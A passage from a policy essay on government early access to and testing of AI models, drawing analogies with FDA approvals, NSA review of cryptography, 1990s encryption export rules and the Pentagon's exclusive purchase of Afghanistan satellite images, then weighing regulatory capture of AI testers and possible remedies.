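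At least on paper, this is a fair reply to the charge that vouchers lowered the standard for approval, but it doesn't address who gets priority. The selection criteria are in a published staff manual, but they are so broad that many more drugs could qualify than the 22 that received vouchers. Jake Auchincloss, a Democratic congressman, called the programme "shrouded in secrecy", according to BioSpace's *9 Months In, FDA’s New Priority Voucher Program Still Clouded With Uncertainty*. RAPS's *Industry groups press FDA for transparency, next steps for CNPV program* reported that industry groups, whose members stood to benefit, also pressed for more openness.

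Makary left in May 2026, and the FDA has awarded no vouchers since. By November it had approved 12 of the 22 drugs. One of Reuters's unnamed sources said the agency had told companies it was not going ahead with the programme, although it still accepted applications. The health department says that the pilot is continuing and that the FDA is using feedback from a June hearing to refine it. McGovern says career scientists have taken back control of the timetable for the nine drugs still waiting.

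A company that cut its prices in the hope of a fast review therefore depended heavily on one official staying in his job. AI developers and their customers run a similar risk when they rely on officials' informal approval of a partner list.

### Patients who cannot wait

The FDA also lets some patients use drugs before approval. During the AIDS crisis of the 1980s, patients demanded access to experimental treatments, and the agency expanded this early access, often called compassionate use. Under its current rules, the patient must have a serious or life-threatening illness and no satisfactory alternative, the possible benefit must justify the risk, and providing the drug must not interfere with the trials needed for approval.

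A doctor applies on behalf of a single patient, and in an emergency the FDA can agree by telephone. It grants almost all requests. The company must also agree to supply the drug, since the FDA can't compel it to. Under a separate law from 2018, some patients can get a drug that has passed the first phase of trials without asking the FDA.

The published criteria concern the patient's need and the drug's risk, so a doctor can check them before applying. A rule for early access to an AI model could work similarly. A hospital might qualify by showing that it runs vulnerable software, has staff who can repair it, and can keep the model secure. If computing power were short, officials or the developer would still have to choose among qualified applicants, but they would have less room to reward political loyalty.

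### What carries over to AI

Some researchers want AI models to go through approval before release. *Certified Safe* (2024) calls for "earnest consideration" of such a system, but recommends several preparatory measures first. Carpenter is more doubtful. He and Carson Ezell argued in *An FDA for AI?* (2024) that simply copying the FDA's method would work poorly for frontier models, because the product is hard to define and the possible harms are deeply uncertain.

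Unlike a drug's active ingredient, which stays the same from the trials to the pharmacy, a model's abilities can change when someone gives it better tools. A model can also harm people who never used it, such as the victims of a cyberattack, whereas most of a drug's harm falls on the people who take it. The timetable is also a problem, because a leading developer may replace its best model more than once during a standard ten-month FDA review.

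Carpenter's point about anticipation probably does apply to AI. If a developer expects officials to test hacking ability, it will spend more on safeguards against hacking and perhaps less on biological risks. Officials can therefore shape research through their choice of tests, even if they never block a model. Genentech's experience suggests that they will shape it badly if developers have to guess what the tests require.

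The FDA's procedures also leave evidence that outsiders can use. Carpenter and his critics used drug withdrawals and warning labels to argue about whether deadlines made approvals worse. Nobody could yet study American AI testing in the same way, because the government publishes neither a list of the models it has reviewed nor a consistent record of harms after release. The FDA has also posted its officials' conflicting memos about the diabetes drug Avandia. In 2016 the head of its drug centre overruled her staff to approve Exondys, a muscular dystrophy drug, and the public found out. If a White House official overruled CAISI's testers, there might be no public record of it.

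A statute, written reasons and a right of appeal would make it harder for American officials to block an AI model on political grounds. But as the vouchers show, a drug company that can challenge a refusal in court still has little recourse if the FDA reviews a competitor's drug eight months faster. A lead of a few weeks can be valuable in AI, so a law on approvals would also need to set the order in which officials review models.

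## Defence: early review of cryptography and satellite images

By law, the FDA sees every new medicine before it goes on sale. American security agencies have also sought early access to civilian technology, usually without a law that clearly gave them the right. From the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, used patent law, research grants, export licences and persuasion to get an early look at new cryptography. In 2001 the Pentagon's mapping agency paid a company not to show its satellite images of Afghanistan to anyone else.

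### Why the NSA wanted to read research first

Until the 1970s, governments did nearly all advanced work on codes in secret. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first exchanging a secret key. A year later Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT turned it into a practical system called RSA.

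Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, writes that the government feared foreign governments might adopt codes that the NSA couldn't break, notice that their existing codes were weak, or learn something that helped them attack American codes. Code equipment stays in use for decades, and some American machines still running in 1982 dated from soon after the Second World War, so one published insight could do lasting damage. But banks and other businesses also needed strong codes to protect against fraud and sabotage, and Wallerstein accepts that too much secrecy could harm national security.

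The NSA had an early look at RSA but did not recognise it. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a declassified history written for the agency, says NSA staff reviewed Rivest's application for a National Science Foundation grant, but its wording was so general that they returned it without comment. Rivest then published a method that government cryptographers had discovered five years earlier and still considered secret.

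### Secrecy orders on private inventions

Patent law gave the NSA a stronger power. A patent applicant must describe the invention to the Patent Office, which can show the application to defence agencies. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if an agency head thinks that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the Patent Office must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. Inventors must therefore either publish without a patent or let officials see the invention first and risk losing the use of it.

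George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order in 1978 for an encryption device. He faced a $10,000 fine and two years in prison if he disclosed how the device worked to anyone except federal agents. The Patent Office didn't justify the order, say how long it would last or explain how he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they planned to sell. After protests and wide press coverage, the government lifted Davida's order in June 1978 and the engineers' in October.

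Inventors whose cases drew less publicity could wait much longer. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), by the House Committee on Government Operations, describes radar-absorbing tiles that the Air Force declassified in 1970, although the secrecy order on the patent application lasted until 1975. Defence agencies had requested more than 41,000 secrecy orders in 40 years, and no court had reviewed whether one was appropriate. The law provided for compensation, but inventors had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945. The department had denied ten and settled eight, five of them only after the inventor sued. The list of subjects the Patent Office used to choose applications for review was also classified, so inventors couldn't check beforehand whether an idea was likely to attract an order.

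### The voluntary review of papers

Most academics don't apply for patents on their theorems, so secrecy orders couldn't stop them from publishing. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private individual, warned the organisers of a conference at Cornell University that papers on cryptography might break the arms-export rules. The conference went ahead, but faculty members presented some graduate students' papers so that their universities would give the presenters legal support. Bobby Inman, who became the NSA's director that month, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the research.

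The legal threat was weak. In May 1978 the Justice Department gave the White House non-binding advice that the export rules were unconstitutional where they restrained scientists from disclosing their own cryptographic ideas, according to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce 1984). The NSA then drafted a law under which a new board could have restricted sensitive work for up to five years, with prison sentences for violations, but Inman saw that Congress was unlikely to pass it.

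He turned to persuasion. At Berkeley he spent an hour in what he called "a dialogue of the deaf" with hostile professors, until a vice chancellor asked them to suppose he was telling the truth about the danger and say how they would deal with it. That led to a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The group rejected compulsory review, partly because its members, none of whom had sought a security clearance for the work, felt unable to judge how much secrecy was needed.

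In 1981 the group proposed a trial in which authors would send their papers to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The agency would reply promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could go to a five-member committee. The NSA's director would appoint two members and the president's science adviser the other three. Authors could ignore the result, or not submit a paper to the NSA at all. Only Davida dissented, warning that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one.

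By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers. It thought two of them affected national security, and it settled both cases with the authors. In one case the agency helped to lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Shamir, who thanked it.

Accounts conflict on how well the scheme worked. Pierce wrote in 1984 that it had failed and that researchers had largely ignored it. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) says it was still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and apparently no lasting harm to research. The figure of 46 papers counts against Pierce's account, because the whole field published fewer than 100 a year. But MIT already routinely sent the NSA all its cryptography results, so some of those papers would probably have reached the agency anyway.

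The NSA had its own doubts about the scheme, mainly because it feared a "blockbuster" paper that nobody submitted, or that journal referees were already reading while its staff considered the risk. That became more likely as the field grew. Wallerstein thought the scheme suited cryptography because the field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and an agency that understood their work. By the 1990s there were many more researchers, a large number outside the United States, and anyone could post a paper online. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle of Xerox, and someone leaked it to an activist who put it on the internet. The scheme seems to have lost its importance without anyone formally ending it.

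Grants gave the NSA somewhat more influence. In 1980 Inman told the National Science Foundation that publishing the likely results of research proposed by Adleman and Rivest would seriously harm national security, and suggested that both men ask the NSA about funding. The foundation itself funded the work, but Adleman's award required him to let the foundation review any results that might need to be classified, and to delay publication for up to 60 days. MIT objected to the same clause and negotiated different wording for Rivest. Pierce mentions another scientist who turned down a foundation grant for fear of NSA control.

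### Quick export approval for weak keys

The NSA had much more leverage over companies because they needed licences to sell encryption abroad. It advised the State and Commerce Departments on those licences and could press companies to change their products.

The most important design choice was often the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. An attacker who knows the method can try every possible key, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The NSA had already bargained over key length in the 1970s, when the Commerce Department's standards bureau (now NIST) wanted a standard code for government computers. The agency gave an IBM researcher, Walter Tuchman, a security clearance and worked with him on IBM's design. Johnson reports that the agency strengthened the design against other kinds of attack but wanted the key cut from 64 bits to 48. The NSA and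 IBM compromised on 56 bits, which made a full search 256 times faster than 64 bits would have allowed. The design became the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

In the early 1990s American software companies asked the White House for faster and more predictable export decisions, and the president's national security adviser told the NSA to work with them. The talks were still going on in June 1992, when the agency answered written questions from a Houston reporter, published in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992). That year the talks led to quick approval for mass-market software with 40-bit keys.

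A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit one. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that could test about 90 billion keys a second. At that rate it could find a 56-bit DES key within ten days and a 40-bit key within about 12 seconds. The companies had obtained faster review by selling foreigners a product that gave little protection against a determined government.

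The NSA told Abernathy that it approved over 90% of the encryption products referred to it for export licences. The controls could still have had a significant effect, because a company that expected a refusal could weaken its product first or not apply, just as drug companies drop compounds they expect the FDA to reject.

Some companies shipped the weak version to Americans too, to avoid maintaining two products. The effects also outlasted the rules. In 2015 researchers found that attackers could still make many browsers and websites use old export-grade keys, because developers had never removed support for them.

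### The 1996 offer: market access for product design

On 1 October 1996 Vice President Al Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit encryption if they committed to building products with key recovery. Key recovery lets someone other than the user unlock the data, usually because an approved agent holds a copy of the key or the means to rebuild it. The government had tried a similar idea in 1993 with the Clipper chip for telephones, and almost every written comment it received opposed the proposed standard.

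The rule came out on 30 December as Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). It moved civilian encryption from the State Department's arms list to the Commerce Department, which thirty years later would use export controls against Anthropic. It set different terms for different designs:

| Product | What the exporter had to provide | What it gained |
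|---|---|---|
| Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | The product, for one review | A decision in as little as seven days |
| 56-bit keys without key recovery | The product, and a plan to develop or market key recovery | Exports until the end of 1998, renewable every six months |
| Key recovery, with any key length | The product, and normally an approved agent to hold the keys | Exports to all but seven countries |
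| Most other encryption | An application for a licence | A case-by-case decision, usually within about 40 days |

The official aim was to protect businesses' data while keeping it readable for police and intelligence agencies. The bureau defined recovery products as ones that let officials with legal authority read the data "without the cooperation or knowledge of the user". It could not require key recovery in products sold in the United States. But if a company built one version for every market, a condition on exports would also change the product Americans bought.

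Suppose a software company would lose $20 million a year in foreign sales if it could offer only 40-bit keys. If developing key recovery in return for a 56-bit licence costs $8 million a year, accepting the offer leaves the company $12 million better off, even if none of its customers wants key recovery. Now suppose a foreign rival sells strong encryption without key recovery, and half the customers the licence was meant to keep choose the rival anyway. The licence then saves only $10 million in sales, and the gain falls to $2 million. If a few more customers leave, the company should refuse the offer.

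The six-month renewals gave officials continuing leverage over each company. Officials checked the company against milestones in its own plan, such as research spending, marketing, and the date for naming an agent to hold keys. A company that had built up foreign sales of 56-bit products could lose the right to sell to new customers if it fell behind. The Commerce Department kept similar leverage over Anthropic when it lifted the controls on Fable 5.

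EPIC, a privacy group, objected that the government would bar exports of encryption products without key recovery after the two years. The rule still let companies support existing customers and, with a licence, sell them reasonable additional quantities. New customers would have had to accept key recovery or weaker keys.

### Competition, courts and the end of the bargain

The bargain depended on foreign customers having few alternatives, but Johnson cites a March 1994 study that counted 1,952 encryption products from 33 countries. President Clinton's order declared that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad, and that courts couldn't examine foreign availability without exposing secrets. That kept companies from using foreign competition as a legal argument, but their customers could still buy elsewhere.

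The government gave up key recovery first. On 31 December 1998, when the offer was due to expire, the Bureau of Export Administration stopped requiring the companies' plans and six-month progress reviews, but kept the technical review of each product. In September 1999 the administration announced that it would allow keys of any length without key recovery, with some exceptions. Congress was considering a bill to loosen the controls, but five committees had produced partly contradictory versions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology*. The bureau's *Revisions to Encryption Items* put the new policy into effect in January 2000.

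Court cases added pressure but never settled whether the licensing rules were constitutional. Daniel Bernstein, who had been a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because officials had told him he needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In May 1999 a federal appeals court in San Francisco ruled two to one that the rules were an unconstitutional restraint on speech, because they gave officials almost unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline for a final decision and allowed no proper review by a court. In September the court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government changed the rules before they decided it. In April 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but sent the case back to a lower court to consider the new rules.

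Foreign competition was probably the main reason the administration relaxed its export controls on encryption. The administration began relaxing them before Bernstein won on appeal, and by then they were costing American companies sales without keeping strong encryption away from foreigners.

The government still reviews some encryption products before export. Under rules last substantially revised in 2021, companies can classify most ordinary encryption products themselves. For more sensitive ones, such as some network equipment and code-breaking tools, they must send technical details to the Commerce Department, which the NSA also sees. They can generally start exporting 30 days later even without a reply, although officials can pause that period if they need more information. Officials still learn how new products work, but they can no longer delay an ordinary one indefinitely by not replying.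 The June 2026 executive order gives AI developers no similar assurance against indefinite delay.

### Paying for exclusive images of Afghanistan

Private companies need a federal licence to operate imaging satellites from the United States. The Colorado company Space Imaging launched one such satellite, Ikonos, in 1999. According to VOA, the licence for Ikonos let the government restrict its activities. People in the industry call this power "shutter control". Ikonos could show objects one metre across, enough to pick out cars and trucks but not individual people. Space Imaging was the only American company selling such precise pictures, according to *U.S. military takes over satellite photos of Afghanistan* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 2001).

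When the United States began bombing Afghanistan on 7 October 2001, the Pentagon's National Imagery and Mapping Agency bought exclusive access to Space Imaging's Ikonos images of the area instead of using shutter control. AFCEA, a military communications association, reported the company's promise that it "will not sell, distribute, release, share or provide" the images to anyone else. The agency paid more than $1.9 million for the first month, plus $20 for each square kilometre of images, with a minimum order of 10,000 square kilometres, or $200,000.

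In November the agency extended the deal for 30 days, which kept the pictures from the public until at least 5 January 2002, according to UPI (2001). UPI called the arrangement "checkbook shutter control". By late February the contract had expired and Space Imaging was offering the withheld images to any customer (Federation of American Scientists, 2002). At the first month's rate, two months of exclusivity cost about $3.8 million, which is trivial compared with the cost of a war.

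Keeping the images private had a security purpose, because up-to-date pictures could have shown the Taliban where American troops and aircraft were. The Pentagon also had a use for the images, although its own spy satellites saw much finer detail. Ikonos images weren't classified, and the contract let the agency share them within the Defense Department. Officials would not tell VOA whether they also wanted to stop journalists from studying the war zone.

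By paying, the Pentagon avoided facing that question in court. News organisations had long objected to shutter control, and an order barring a company from selling pictures to newspapers would have risked a lawsuit over free speech. But a newspaper has no obvious right to buy pictures already promised to another customer. The government therefore didn't have to show that any particular image was dangerous, and the ban could cover refugee camps as well as airfields.

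Space Imaging was short of money and did well out of the deal, but outsiders were worse off. *Their Spy in the Sky*, in The Nation, complains that journalists and human rights groups lost a way to check disputed claims about bomb damage. *Coverage of Terrorism*, in Nieman Reports, compares the deal to "preclusive buying" in the Second World War, when the United States bought tungsten and other minerals to keep them from Nazi Germany. Unlike tungsten, the same picture can be sold many times, so the agency was mostly paying to keep other people from seeing it.

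Rival satellites limited what that payment could achieve. Eros A1, which belonged to an Israeli-led company, took pictures of the war that were available nowhere else, according to Nieman Reports. The French government stopped Spot Image from selling its less detailed pictures of Afghanistan to any other customer, FlightGlobal reported. Buying out one company worked well only while few others had comparable cameras and friendly governments controlled some of them. The Commerce Department's 2020 licensing rules reflect this limit, placing the fewest restrictions on satellites whose images are no better than those available from foreign companies and the strictest on new capabilities.

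A government could control early access to an AI model in the same way. If the White House had bought the spare computing capacity for Mythos in April 2026, instead of reportedly objecting to new users, the other organisations would still have had to wait, but Anthropic would have been paid for the delay. The excluded organisations would have had even less to challenge than the companies left off the GPT-5.6 list. However, the purchase would have limited access only until another developer offered a comparable model, as OpenAI soon did.

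## Regulatory capture: who gains influence over whom

In the encryption and satellite cases, officials got what they wanted from companies. The theory of regulatory capture describes the reverse, where companies steer the officials who oversee them. Critics of early access to AI models worry about both, but evidence of one is often weak evidence of the other.

### Stigler on what industries want from government

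George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) is the founding text on regulatory capture, although Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that the phrase never appears in it. Stigler, an economist at Chicago, argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. Governments can tax, forbid and compel, and companies want to use those powers to get cash subsidies, control over the entry of new rivals, help against substitute products, and price-fixing.

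Control over entry can be worth more to established companies than cash. The American oil industry obtained import quotas that cost consumers $5 billion a year, when $2.5 billion in cash would have been just as attractive to the companies. Stigler argued that the industry chose quotas because existing refiners would have had to share a cash subsidy with every new refiner. Trusted-partner status for AI models has a similar appeal, because a security company gains more from early access if few of its competitors have it.

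Stigler tested his theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when railways were losing freight to them. He expected stricter limits where railways relied on short hauls, which trucks could easily take over, and looser ones where many farmers owned trucks or the roads were good. For four-wheel trucks, these three factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits across the 48 states. This is consistent with railways having lobbied for the limits but doesn't prove it, since states with short railway hauls may have differed in other ways, such as having busier roads.

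Texas and Louisiana provide better evidence. Both states limited a truck to a 7,000-pound load if it served two or more railway stations, and so competed with trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Road damage can't explain that difference.

An essay in ProMarket calls overclaiming Stigler's most notable weakness. Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, takes a less absolute view than Stigler, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He points out that rules can make people safer and still burden small companies more than large ones. The 2010 US banking reforms, for example, drove many smaller banks out of business.

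### Influence without bribes

Later researchers found subtler routes to capture. Officials who don't understand a technology ask the people who do, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) notes that in AI those people mostly work for dominant companies with interests of their own. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, stresses that capture can happen without corruption. Companies can also withhold information or send officials more than they can read. The legal scholar James Kwak added "cultural capture", in which regulators come to share the industry's assumptions, perhaps without noticing.

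These ideas make capture easier to suspect and harder to prove. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, therefore proposed a stricter test. (Carpenter is the political scientist who studied drug approvals.) A critic who alleges capture has to show three things:

- what the public interest is, in terms specific enough for someone to prove them wrong
- that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest
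- that the industry meant to bring about that change, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it

A motive for capture does not prove that capture occurred. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the new federal railway commission, arguing that it would come to take "the business and railroad view of things". Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it proves only that one man with a stake in the outcome predicted it.

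Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Under weak capture, the public is worse off than it should be but still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, it would be better to abolish or completely replace the rules. Companies can also capture an agency to weaken its rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, and deregulation does not fix that problem.

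The hardest part of the test is defining the public interest. Carpenter later suggested in ProMarket that the purposes written into statutes could define it. That would work for the EU's AI Office, which enforces a detailed law, but not for CAISI, because Congress has never defined its duties. Someone who accuses CAISI of serving the wrong interests therefore has to define the public interest themselves.

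### What researchers have found in AI policy

The most careful study so far is *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* by Wei, Ezell and colleagues. In early 2024 they interviewed 17 AI policy experts from government, universities and civil society, none of whom then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. In 15 interviews, the experts named agenda-setting, where companies shape which problems and solutions officials consider, as an important channel of influence. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence through academics in ten, and control of information in nine.

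Most of the experts interviewed did not think that companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more about weak or absent rules than about rules that keep out competitors, which only three of them discussed. One said that regulatory barriers to entry hardly matter when training a model costs a billion dollars. The experts gave 14 different goals for AI regulation, which shows how hard it would be to agree on what the public interest is.

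The interviews took place before the government had any say over who got a new model first, so they are a poor guide to trusted-partner lists. Their emphasis on weak rules is still a reason to look for corrosive capture, such as shorter tests or a narrower scope, as well as for barriers to entry.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, they describe AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law. They searched news articles about major international AI events for methods of influence and found 27 established patterns of corporate capture, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. News coverage is good evidence that companies tried to influence policy, but much weaker evidence of what officials would have done otherwise, which Carpenter and Moss's test also requires.

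### Three different accusations

Critics of early access make at least three accusations, each of which needs different evidence: that developers capture the testers, that the government uses testers to steer developers, and that large developers and officials together shut out rivals.

#### Developers capture the tester

To show that a company had captured a tester, a critic would need evidence that the tester softened, delayed or dropped a result to suit the company, and that the company sought the change. METR's heavily redacted November assessment of Anthropic is the closest case, because Anthropic's role in the redactions is not in doubt. But the redactions may have served the public interest, and there is no sign that they changed METR's conclusions.

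The cut in the government's testing window from 90 days to 30 looks more like corrosive capture, because companies reportedly lobbied for a shorter period. To complete the argument, a critic would also have to show that the cut went against the public interest because the longer window would have protected people better, even with the longer wait for defenders.

#### The government uses the tester to steer developers

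The policy serves officials rather than the industry, so this isn't capture as Carpenter and Moss define it. Elected leaders are entitled to direct an agency, so White House control of CAISI isn't an abuse in itself. A critic needs to show that officials changed a test, its timing or its use for reasons other than the model's danger. Good evidence would be a message linking a test result to an unrelated demand, or different treatment of two similar models.

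ABC News described an informal reporting line from CAISI to the White House. It would give officials an opportunity to do this, but there is no public evidence that they have.

The export-control letter on Fable 5 is stronger evidence of an unstated purpose because its terms, like those of the Texas truck limits, don't fit the danger that officials described. That purpose may not have been to punish Anthropic, and CAISI seems to have had little part in the decision. The letter therefore shows that the government pressured a developer, but not that it used a tester to do so.

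#### Large developers and officials shut out rivals

This is closest to Stigler's theory. A critic would have to show that a rule harms smaller competitors more than safety requires, that large developers wanted this effect, and that they influenced the officials who wrote the rule. Harm to small companies alone isn't enough, as Peltzman's example of bank regulation shows.

The August testing framework meets part of this standard, since large developers commented on the draft and benefit from the framework's secrecy. But there is no public evidence that they asked for secrecy or for the exclusion of others, and the framework exempts open models, which compete with theirs. The companies' unpublished comments on the draft would probably settle whether the framework meets the rest of the standard.

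Stigler's own data also show that large companies don't always win when the government distributes favours. Under the oil import quotas, the smallest refiners could import 11.4% of their daily needs and the largest only 3.8%, because small companies had more political influence than their size would suggest.

### Staff who move between testers and developers

People move between AI companies and testing bodies in both directions. Paul Christiano, who had led a safety team at OpenAI, became head of AI safety at the US institute in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left in 2025 and joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the British institute, had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR.

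Developers also recruit from the wider government. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *美国AI巨头打响华盛顿关系战* (2026) that Anthropic appointed at least two former Trump administration officials in 2026, one of them to its board, and that OpenAI is hiring from the administration too. Developers also hire Democrats, as Beaty (2026) describes in *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials*.

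A tester who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be lenient. A 2018 study by Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that US patent examiners granted more patents to the firms that later hired them. But a tester could also try to impress future employers by finding serious flaws. Researchers could check which effect is stronger in AI by comparing testers' findings with their later careers, but CAISI currently publishes too little about American models to make this possible.

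Shared backgrounds may matter more than job offers. Kalkar and colleagues write that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with developers' staff. They relay a warning from researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, that people from the same social circles tend to hold similar views about which risks matter. An honest evaluator could therefore overlook a problem that nobody in those circles thinks about.

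The usual safeguards make it harder to recruit evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues support barring evaluators from assessing a company in which they or their immediate family hold shares. This rule is easy to justify, but it excludes many former employees, whom developers often pay partly in shares. A ban on joining a developer for a year or two after testing its models would reduce the temptation to be lenient, but it would also make a public job less attractive to people who could earn far more elsewhere.

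### Does the expertise exist anywhere else?

Besides staff, testers depend on developers for access to the models, often free of charge, and sometimes for computing power. One of Wei's interviewees said that some government posts exist only because someone outside government pays for them.

The best defence of these arrangements is that almost no one outside the industry has the necessary knowledge. A tester who has never trained a large model may not know what to ask for, or may conclude that a model is weak when the test was badly configured. Wei and colleagues accept that industry involvement is inevitable and useful, particularly for technical expertise. One interviewee feared that AI would follow nuclear energy in the 1950s, when few credible experts were independent of the industry.

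This defence is strong for questions about how developers train and monitor their models, but weaker for questions about harm. Security agencies know how hackers attack a power station, public laboratories know which steps in making a pathogen are difficult, and hospitals and banks know how their own systems fail. The British institute, for example, drew on the National Cyber Security Centre for its Zero Energy network.

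Wei and colleagues recommend building technical expertise in government and civil society and funding it independently. That will take years, and in the meantime a testing body without former developers would probably be worse at its job. But it can involve other people in choosing the tests and deciding the final wording.

### Remedies and their weak points

#### Rules for officials

Published criteria would let a small developer or an aspiring trusted partner see whether officials treated it like everyone else. But criteria must be precise to restrain anyone, and large companies can shape precise criteria while officials draft them. For example, a developer could press for a hacking benchmark on which its own models look safe. Officials could reduce this risk by publishing the drafts and every company's comments, which would also provide the missing evidence of intent.

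A fixed time limit on reviews removes the threat of endless delay, but officials can get around it by calling a submission incomplete. Allowing them only one request for missing material, early in the review, would limit this. Officials may also rush as the deadline approaches, although researchers still dispute whether such rushing made drug approvals less safe.

Requiring officials to give written reasons and allowing developers to appeal makes it harder for officials to act on a grudge, but these procedures are expensive. Stigler cites an estimate that the costs of federal reviews, including delay, made natural gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. A large developer can afford such costs more easily than a small one, and either may decide not to appeal if it needs the same officials' goodwill for its next model. Excluded competitors should also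 be able to appeal, because a developer that benefits from favouritism won't challenge it.

#### A right to publish

Automatic publication would work better than a right to publish. A right to publish would let testers warn the public over the objections of a developer or a minister, but a tester that wants access to the next model may hesitate to use that right. Under automatic publication, the tester would release a short summary on a fixed date, after the developer has had time to repair any flaws. Someone other than the developer and the tester's political superiors would have to decide what to leave out.

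#### A levy paid into a common pool

When developers hire their own evaluators, a strict evaluator risks losing work to a lenient one. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks that failed to get a top rating from one agency could try another. They propose that developers pay compulsory, sliding-scale fees into a pool. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluators and pay them for completing agreed stages of work, whatever they found. A developer could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest but could not pick the replacement. Part of the money would be reserved for repeat tests that neither the developers nor the original evaluators could block.

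Such a fee could be small. If developers had combined sales of $100 billion a year, a 0.1% levy on those sales would raise $100 million, more than six times CAISI's 2026 budget.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing schemes, but none of them does everything they want:

| Scheme | Who pays | Weak point as a model for AI |
|---|---|---|
| US board that oversees company auditors | Public companies and brokers, by law | The fee pays for the overseer, and companies still choose their own auditors |
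| "Skilled person" reviews of British financial firms | The firm under review | The regulator may let the firm appoint the reviewer |
| Meta's Oversight Board | Meta, through a trust that began with $130 million | The board needs Meta to keep adding money |
| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and vehicle makers | Either funder could reduce its share |

A pool funded by a levy on developers would protect evaluators from individual developers. But if three or four companies paid most of the levy, they could lobby together over its size, as drug companies do over their fees. Whoever appointed the pool's administrator would also gain influence over every evaluator at once. If the Commerce Department made the appointment, the pool would reduce the danger of capture by developers but give officials another way to pressure those developers.

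#### Equal access for several testers

Giving several testers the same model makes it harder for a developer or an official to suppress a finding. If each of three testers has a 30% chance of missing or playing down a serious problem, and their errors are independent, all three will do so only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If they learned their methods at the same companies and run similar tests, their errors will tend to coincide, and the figure could be close to 30%. A foreign government institute, a non-profit and a team of security specialists would therefore be better than three groups of former OpenAI employees.

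Each additional tester takes up the developer's staff time and increases the risk of a leak. Testers also have to get the same depth of access at the same time, which rules out requests to test first, like the one the White House made in September.
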